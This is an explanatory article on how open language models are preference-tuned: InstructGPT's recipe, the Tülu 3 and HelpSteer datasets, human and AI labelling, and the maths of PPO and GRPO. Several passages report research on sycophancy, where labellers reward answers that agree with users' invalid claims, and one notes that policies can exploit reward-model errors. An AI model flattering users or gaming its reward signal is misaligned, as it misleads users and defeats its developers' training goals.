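# How open language models are trained on preferences after instruction tuning

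## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and how does it differ from instruction tuning?

Preference-based fine-tuning, or preference tuning, trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A judge reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, and the training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. The judge was a paid worker in early systems but is now often another language model. Developers usually apply preference tuning to a model that can already answer questions, to make its answers clearer, safer or more useful. OpenAI used a version of it for ChatGPT in 2022.

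Preference-based fine-tuning is part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (SFT, also called instruction tuning), preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Lambert helped build several of the open models in this history, including Zephyr and Tülu, so the textbook is also a participant's account.

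### One prompt through the stages

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates comparisons with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old". The same prompt also shows what each stage of training changes.

A base model, which has only been through its first training on web text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a given text. It treats the prompt as the opening of a document. If the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old, the model may continue with a request to explain gravity to a 6-year-old, because such requests often come in lists. It may do this even if it has learned plenty about the moon landing. Lambert's book gives a similar example, in which a base model follows a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. OpenAI's *Aligning language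 models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem to the training goal. GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user wants.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. A person or a stronger model writes each answer, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different, and developers don't train the model to predict the prompt, so it learns to answer requests rather than write them. After thousands of examples, the model answers the moon prompt with an explanation. But it has seen only one answer to each training prompt, with every token treated as correct, and it has no evidence about any other answer.

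Preference tuning starts from that model and compares two answers to the same request. In Lambert's example, answer A begins "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and then describes the spacecraft's descent and the collection of samples. Answer B says that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts walked around and came home safely. Both respond to the request, but most six-year-olds wouldn't understand A. The judge marks B as chosen and A as rejected, and training shifts probability from A towards B.

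Training the model only to imitate B would not necessarily make A less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising B's probability lowers the total for the other answers, but A shares its subject and some of its words with B and could even become more likely too. Training on the pair targets the difference between the two answers, which here is mostly the level of the language. According to Lambert, SFT works token by token, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference tuning, works on the response as a whole.

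### What a comparison adds to an example

Most people find it easier to recognise a good explanation for a child than to write one. Lambert counts this among the core reasons why preference data work, whether the judge is a person or a model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's researchers came to the same view through experience. Many of them had at first preferred written examples, which give a denser signal. But annotators write unevenly, so a model that imitates them learns from careless answers as well as good ones, and it cannot write better than the best annotator. The same annotators agree more when they compare answers, and they can choose sensibly between two answers that none of them could have written.

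These were one team's reflections on one project, not tested in a controlled experiment, and part of the argument is now out of date. Developers now take most of their example answers from strong language models, which, according to Lambert, write better than most people can at that scale, so the skill of human annotators no longer limits SFT as it did in 2023.

The rejected answer is useful because it shows which habits the model should drop, information that a collection of good answers lacks. If a model tends to address children in the language of an encyclopedia, answer A puts that habit in the training data as an example of what to avoid.

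The gap between judging and writing answers may also explain why RLHF gives the strongest results. RLHF first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. In theory, the extra step can only lose information, because the scoring model learns only from the comparisons, and the answers the assistant writes during training add nothing new about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examined several explanations for why RLHF still does best. It found most support for the idea that, where good answers are easier to recognise than to produce, a model that scores answers is also easier to learn from the data than one that writes them. The later training then has to search only among assistants whose answers would satisfy some fairly simple scoring model. This explanation applies only to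 tasks where judging is easier than writing. It also concerns two ways of using comparisons, so it only indirectly supports the claim that training on comparisons works better than training on examples.

Judges also disagree with one another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the workers who supplied their comparisons agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About one label in four would have been reversed if a different worker had supplied it.

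The label "chosen" is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than its rival, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Suppose one answer dates the moon landing to 1968 and the other to 1869. A judge could reasonably choose the first. Instruction tuning on that answer would teach the model a false date, whereas the preference pair records only that the first answer is less bad than the second. Developers therefore don't need to find a correct answer for every prompt, but a chosen answer in a preference dataset may be false.

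### The working vocabulary

Much of the terminology comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things and adjusts to the rewards it gets. The *policy* is the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability. Before preference tuning, for example, it might make answer A twice as likely as answer B. The *reference model* is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, usually the SFT model. Developers penalise the policy for moving far from the reference model, because a model trained only to raise its score can lose abilities it had at the start.

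A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. After training on many preference pairs, it should score the preferred answer in a pair higher than the other, and it can then score answers that no person has read.

Preference data are *on-policy* when the answers come from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the term requires the very latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people who work on preference data use it more loosely, for answers from the same family of models. The preference data described in *Tülu 3* (2024), which announced a family of assistants from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), included both on-policy answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model and off-policy answers from other developers' assistants.

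*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The policy earns a reward only if, for example, its arithmetic is correct, its code passes the tests, or every sentence begins with the required letter. These checks cannot determine whether a child would understand an explanation of the moon landing, so developers still need someone's judgement for prompts like that.

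Two further terms describe what a developer publishes. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model *open-weight* if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, as with Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. A *fully open* model, which Lambert calls open source, also comes with its training data and code, as with Ai2's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company releases much but not all of the data. Openness can also differ between stages of a single model's training. Ai2 published the data and code for every step of Tülu 3's post-training, but it started from a Llama 3 base model, which Meta had released as weights only.

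An outsider who has only a model's weights can test how the finished model behaves, but needs the data and code to repeat the preference tuning, change one part of it, and see the effect.

### The InstructGPT recipe

Open developers set out to copy the training method of InstructGPT, a closed model based on GPT-3 that OpenAI described in early 2022. Customers could use it through OpenAI's paid interface but could not download it. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and trained the model in three steps.

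1. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors themselves.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers by the company's models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one sitting produced a good deal of data. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. It had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest policy, because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.
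3. On about 31,000 customer prompts, this time with no human labels at all, the policy wrote answers and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty at every token for departing from the SFT model.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps, each time collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. OpenAI did some of this, though most of its comparisons came from models trained only with SFT.

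In the best-known result, the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That result reflects both SFT and preference tuning. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had received only SFT better measures the effect of preference tuning, and Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won that comparison 73.4% of the time. A separate group of workers, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. Still, both groups came from the same two suppliers, and the researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, not to human values at large. Scores also fell on some public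 tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step.

OpenAI said the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert holds a similar view of light post-training, but argues that this view describes the leading models less and less well as reinforcement learning takes up more of their compute.

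Open groups had trouble copying the published recipe. Lambert recalls that they could not afford human data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million a time, and that in 2023 many developers doubted whether they needed anything beyond instruction tuning.

### How open recipes changed, 2023 to 2026

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, dates the main recipes roughly by year. With the first open successes of 2023 added, the outline is this:

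- **Late 2023: direct training on small AI-labelled datasets.** Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in May, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It led to no influential model until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. Zephyr-Beta followed in October and Tülu 2 in November. The dataset behind this wave, UltraFeedback, took its ratings from a language model instead of paid workers.
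- **2024: more stages.** Ai2 judged that progress in fully open methods had largely stalled after that first burst, while Meta's Llama 3.1 went through several rounds of training with several methods. Ai2's answer in November was Tülu 3, which combined SFT, DPO on pairs from 200,000 to 300,000 prompts, and a short final stage of RLVR.
- **2025: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.** DeepSeek-R1, released in January, made a long run of RLVR the centre of the recipe. Reward models for general preferences came in at the last stage, next to the automatic checks. Preference pairs did not vanish from open recipes: course slides by Lambert and Timbers show Olmo 3, from the end of the year, with DPO still in place between SFT and RLVR.
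- **2026: specialists merged by distillation.** Xiaomi's developers, in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), describe training separate teacher models for fields such as coding, search, mathematics and safety, and then combining them in one student. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher for that field supplies a correction at every token.

By Lambert's count, DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten such teachers and Kimi K3 used nine, while *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports twelve. Merging the teachers into one student preserves some abilities better than others. In Xiaomi's figures, the student's score on a mathematics contest rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its best teacher's, but its score on creative-writing prompts fell from 90.1 to 86.2. A strong teacher can also make the process unstable, as a larger mathematics teacher from outside the student's own line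 of training did in the experiments of *MOPD* (2026). Developers are far from unanimous about the method, and those who use it still need a training signal for qualities that no program can check. For helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi used a language model to grade each answer against a written list of criteria.

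## Where do the preference data come from?

The label in a preference pair can come from a person, from a language model, or from a rule that a program can check. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that many teams new to RLHF still do without human labelling because of its cost and the organisation it requires. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has published all its human preference data together with the methods for collecting them.

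### How people record a preference

A labeller can rate one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5, or compare two answers and say which is better. Developers can later turn ratings into pairs by matching a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt. But most ask for a comparison, and often also ask how much better the preferred answer is. On a 5-point scale, 1 means that answer A is much better, 3 is a tie, and 5 means that answer B is much better. In its early work, Anthropic used an 8-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the labeller had to favour one answer. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred.

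Nvidia collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how labellers first rated each of two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compared them. The comparisons mostly followed the ratings. But when two answers had the same rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which ratings alone would not have shown. In the researchers' early experiments, reward models also learned less well from pairs derived from ratings than from direct comparisons.

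Nvidia's labellers could reject both answers as invalid but could not rate them as equal, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Even so, the average preference was about zero for 22% of the pairs, because some labellers preferred one answer and some the other. These labellers may have disagreed only because they had to choose.

Real users ask follow-up questions, so developers also collect comparisons within conversations. Usually the labeller compares only the answers to the last message. If the labeller compares answers at every turn, the conversation continues from the chosen answer and yields several pairs. The same person then has to write the messages and judge the replies, because waiting for someone else would interrupt the conversation. Lambert asks whether this arrangement encourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them,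 and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question.

### What a labelling contract involves

Developers who want human labels usually buy them from data companies such as Scale AI. These companies have a limited supply of workers and, in Lambert's account, favour famous customers and those with large budgets. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, which they rarely publish. The buyer has to reserve labellers weeks ahead for work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding.

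Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers a batch of labels each week for six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks to narrow the goals and correct the method, and expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, training on the labels should visibly improve the model. If it doesn't, the labels keep arriving, now for answers from a model that the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that they never used to train a final model. He writes that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

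In a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert recalls commissioning human data while at Hugging Face. Larger projects cost far more. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2, none of which was available to other researchers. Vendors' standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the labels, which helps explain why so few human datasets are open.

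### The public human datasets

The oldest general datasets still in use are HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in April 2022, and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from April 2023. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. HH-RLHF is in English only, while OpenAssistant covers several languages. Their permissive licences (MIT or Apache 2.0) allow commercial use. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, criticise both datasets for simple prompts and weak quality control, and HH-RLHF also for taking its answers from a few weak models. The paper promotes Nvidia's own datasets, but some evidence supports its criticism. Large reward models trained on HH-RLHF or OpenAssistant scored no more than 60% on a test of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. A similar model trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer2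 scored above 80%.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Scale AI had three to five labellers judge most English-language pairs. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The raw labels scored 0.489, a moderate level. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the near-ties raised it to 0.878. Agreement rose because the researchers had removed much of the disagreement, not because the labellers had become more reliable, so the 7,118 remaining pairs under-represent questions on which people differ.

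The successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 comparisons, about 46% of them on general topics and the rest on science, code and 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but not consult a language model. After similar filtering, agreement was 0.890. The labellers skipped requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, so a model can learn almost nothing about those subjects from the dataset.

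Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects preferences from the public. Visitors to the website write a prompt, read replies from two models, and vote for one, call a tie or reject both. LMSYS released 33,000 of these conversations in 2023, and LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 more, dating from April to July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 53 models in the newer set. Visitors judge replies to their own questions, which no paid labeller can do. But each comparison has only one vote, so nobody can calculate how often people would agree.

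| Dataset | Labellers | Comparisons | Languages | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI workers | 7,118 after filtering | English | Usually 3 to 5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Workers from Scale AI and Translated | 40,476 | English and 13 others | 3 to 5 |
| Arena Human Preference | Website visitors | About 140,000 | Many | 1 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 233,319 | Several | 10 or more for over 2,500 prompts |

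Both HelpSteer datasets and the newer Arena set have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with credit.

People labelling preferences can choose only among the answers they see, and more careful labelling can't fix this. Meta built the Community Alignment dataset to address the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want religious comfort and others would not, but if every candidate answer is secular, the labels cannot record the difference.

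Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that reflected different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Adding randomness to the choice of words did not reliably add variety in values. Asking one model to write four answers together and represent diverse values worked better, raising the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment from samples of people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

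### From UltraFeedback to Tülu 3

The judge behind UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Ai2 adapted its pipeline for Tülu 3 in four steps.

1. **Prompts.** Ai2 reused prompts from its SFT data and added new ones, including UltraFeedback's prompts and requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It removed prompts that UltraFeedback had taken from TruthfulQA, because Ai2 used that benchmark for testing.
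2. **Answers.** Four models, drawn at random from a pool of open and closed ones, each answered the prompt.
3. **Scores.** A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. **Pairs.** Ai2 averaged the four ratings. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one.

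Suppose four explanations of the moon landing have average scores of 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 2. The first becomes the chosen answer, but the rejected answer might be the poor one with a 2 or the nearly equal one with a 4.5. The pair records only which answer scored higher, so training treats both cases the same.

Ai2 updated the pool with newer models and used GPT-4o as the judge. For some prompts, it paired an answer from the model being trained (an on-policy answer) with one from a different model. In its tests, this gave better average results than using only other models' answers. The final datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Compared with training on UltraFeedback, they raised the average score by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. Ai2 suspects that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's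 answers came from models weaker than it. If so, an AI-generated dataset becomes less useful as models improve, even when its labels are correct.

The number of prompts mattered more than the number of pairs. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and Ai2 expanded it to 383,000 pairs by pairing the answers in more ways. The model trained on the larger set did about as well as one trained on 64,000 pairs.

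Ai2 also used five judges to label data from the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored highest, and the one trained on labels from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.1 points lower. This suggests that developers don't need one particular judge. But the judges may share mistakes, and average benchmark scores might not reveal them.

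### Pairs built by rule

For some prompts, a developer can create a preference pair without asking anyone which answer is better. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. For instructions about form, Lambert gives the example "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The developer prompts a model with and without the lowercase instruction. The answer to the full prompt becomes the chosen one, and the answer with ordinary capitals the rejected one. Both go into the dataset under the full prompt, and a short program can confirm the label.

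For Tülu 3, Ai2 made nearly 20,000 preference pairs from prompts with several constraints and a good answer to each prompt. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, so that an answer to the new version would break the original instructions. That answer was paired with the good one as the rejected response. These pairs clearly improved scores on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following, with little harm to the average score. Similar sets for mathematics and code did not improve scores even on the tests they targeted.

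Programs can also check a judge's choices. Ai2 added constraints to more than 66,000 prompts, took the chosen answers from its ordinary judging pipeline, and tested whether they met the constraints. Only about 26,000 passed, so roughly 60% failed to do what the prompt asked. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong to choose those answers, since a chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives. Adding the checked pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average score, and Ai2 used unchecked pairs in the final dataset.

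A rule can't check whether the description of the ocean is good. Developers can also skip the judge by always choosing the stronger model's answer, as Ai2 later did for many of Olmo 3's pairs, but that assumes the stronger model is right.

### Cost and bias compared

A language model can label pairs in bulk, without the need to recruit, train and contract human annotators. Ai2 chose GPT-4o for this partly because it cost less per request than the alternatives and could process requests in batches. Even so, Skywork AI considered it too expensive to have language models check every pair in its dataset of 40 million.

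Human and AI labellers both respond to things other than quality, such as the order of the answers. Nvidia's human labellers for HelpSteer2 preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Part of this 5.1-point gap may exist because stronger models' answers appeared second more often. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 research that put the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude as judges between 25% and 75%. Those models are now old, and developers can reduce the problem by randomising the order.

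A judge model's biases are hard to remove from the preference data it labels. Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models that learned to write like it. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, GPT-4 picked the better one 86.0% of the time, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. A dataset labelled by GPT-4 passes GPT-4's errors on to every model trained on it. OpenAI's terms also restrict some commercial uses of such data.

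### Dividing the work between people and models

If language models label the easy cases correctly, people need to label only the difficult ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find the difficult cases. The Microsoft-led team had a language model label the whole dataset, then trained a reward model on those labels. A reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share, so when it scores a pair's rejected answer above the chosen one, the label is probably wrong or the case is hard. The method automatically flips the labels that conflict most with its scores, sends the next group to people, and retrains the reward model on the corrected data, repeating the process several times.

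On HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, this method matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on all the human labels. Some of that success may be due to the poor quality of the human labels in HH-RLHF, which a more consistent labeller could improve on.

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, used both people and models on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs that other groups had published. In more than 99% of these pairs, language models had written the prompts, the answers or both.

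The researchers began with fewer than a million pairs and worked in eight rounds. People labelled a gold set under a strict protocol. They received written guidance for each pair and could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but they made the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the gold set. Where it made mistakes, they found similar pairs in the pool and had language models label them, with related human-labelled pairs as examples. They used those labels in the next round of training.

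The second stage was automated and covered the rest of the 40 million pairs. A pair could be kept if the reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair, again using human-labelled examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

Curation mattered more than quantity. In a trial with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. The final reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the curated pairs, beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. Adding some of the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised its average score from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many public preference labels mark the worse response as the better one, although the researchers lacked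 the resources to check the reversed pairs thoroughly.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often different labelling methods matched the gold labels. They separated objective questions, such as whether code works, from subjective ones.

| Labelling method | Agreement, objective | Agreement, subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
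| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The combined methods had an advantage in this comparison because people with access to language models had produced the gold labels. The comparison measures how well each method reproduces Skywork's protocol, which is not quite the same as how well it identifies the better answer.

In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised reward models' average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Another experiment varied what the human labellers were given. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, by 1.1 when they also had written guidance, and by 3.2 when they could also use search and language models. Most of the benefit of human labelling therefore came from the guidance and tools, and unaided human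 judgement did little better than a language model.

Differences between the experiments may explain why language models alone did poorly here, while Tülu 3 succeeded with GPT-4o's labels. Skywork filtered existing pairs and tested reward models, while Ai2 generated new answers and tested finished assistants. Liu and colleagues also could not afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale. AI judges have improved since 2025, so Skywork's experiment probably understates what AI labels can do now.

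### Whose preferences the labels record

Skywork's protocol favoured objective questions with little controversy, and labellers discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia told labellers to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers.

It also matters who labels the data. In HelpSteer3, 57% of the labellers for general topics were in the United States and 17% in Britain, while 35% of those for code were in India or Egypt. Scale AI's labellers often called one answer clearly better, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual part, gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their workers differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less.

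*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared how much labellers in different datasets favoured agreeable answers. A language model rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to openly endorsing it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Arena's data and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

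The researchers think the labellers' roles may explain part of the difference. Arena's visitors judge replies to their own messages and may choose what pleases them. Community Alignment recruited people from several countries for a study of values, and they may have judged with more detachment. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labellers.

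Instructions influence AI judges in a similar way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose grading criteria either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

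## How does a model learn from a preference pair?

A preference pair records only which response was chosen, but training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps and needs a number that gets slightly better or worse with each one. Most methods get that number from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that gives each competitor a score and predicts the winner from the difference between two scores. RLHF uses the formula to train a separate reward model, while DPO applies it directly to the policy.

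### Turning comparisons into scores

Write R(y) for the score of answer y. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that answer B beats answer A as:

P(B beats A) = σ(R(B) − R(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the moon-landing explanation written for a child (answer B) scores 1.2 and the encyclopedic one (answer A) scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that a judge will choose B 69% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, because the prediction depends only on their difference.

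The formula assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale. If a third answer, C, beats B 69% of the time and B beats A 69% of the time, the formula implies that C beats A 83% of the time. It can't represent preferences that run in a circle, such as C over B, B over A, and A over C. A figure of 69% can also mean either that every judge wavers or that 69% of judges firmly prefer B and the rest firmly prefer A, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

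To build a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token of an answer into one number. They then train it to reduce this loss, the penalty for a poor prediction:

Reward-model loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

Logarithms here and below are natural. With scores of 1.2 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.37. With the scores swapped, it is 1.17. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows but never reaches zero, so each pair keeps pushing the two scores apart. Lambert writes that developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

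### What RLHF maximises

RLHF adjusts the policy to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the training prompts:

Expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to answer y for the same prompt. The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

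Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model makes A twice as likely as B. If the policy reverses those odds, its expected reward rises from 0.67 to 0.93, a gain of 0.27, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.23. With β at 1, the penalty cancels most of the gain, but with β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.02.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answer the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt. Without the penalty, a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as over-optimisation.

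### One update of PPO

An ordinary training step follows the slope of the loss, but the slope of the RLHF objective cannot be computed directly because the policy writes its answers by randomly choosing separate tokens. Reinforcement learning estimates the slope from sampled answers instead. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses four models to do this: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) explains that the critic begins as a copy of the reward model. It learns to predict, at every token, the reward the finished answer will receive.

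*ReaL* (2024) breaks one round of training into six operations on these models:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The reference model computes the probability it would have given to each token. Wherever the policy gave a token a higher probability than the reference model did, the training program subtracts a penalty from the reward at that token.
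4. The critic predicts the outcome at each token. The difference between the actual outcome and this prediction is the *advantage*. If the critic expected 0.6 and the answer earned 1.1 after penalties, the advantage is 0.5.
5. The training program updates the policy, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
6. It updates the critic to bring its predictions closer to the outcomes.

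PPO limits the size of the fifth step. Developers often make several adjustments on one batch, and after the first of them the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ between its current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. The contribution of a token with advantage A is:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function holds ρ within a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of the old value. A token that has moved in the wrong direction still receives a full correction. Lambert says that one to four adjustments per batch are common. The first adjustment is the same as in simpler methods because ρ starts at 1.

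The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it is also hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which gives the critic little evidence for learning to predict accurately at every earlier token.

### One update of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek went on to use it for its large open-weight models, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. One update works as follows:

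1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores every answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer.
4. It updates the policy with the same clipping as PPO. The KL penalty enters the loss directly instead of reducing the reward at each token.

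If four answers score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, their average is 0.7 and their standard deviation is about 0.37. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly 1.36, 0.54, −0.82 and −1.09. Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely, including those in any poor sentence. With its critic, PPO can in principle give a good opening and a bad ending of the same answer different advantages.

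Dividing by the standard deviation means that tiny differences between nearly equal answers can produce full-sized updates. If the four scores lay ten times closer together, the advantages would be exactly the same. With right-or-wrong scores, the division also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right or wrong. A correct answer gets an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only correct one in 16, but only 1 if half are correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Lambert notes that removing the extra weight has a drawback too, because a hard problem with a single correct answer may be the most valuable one in the batch.

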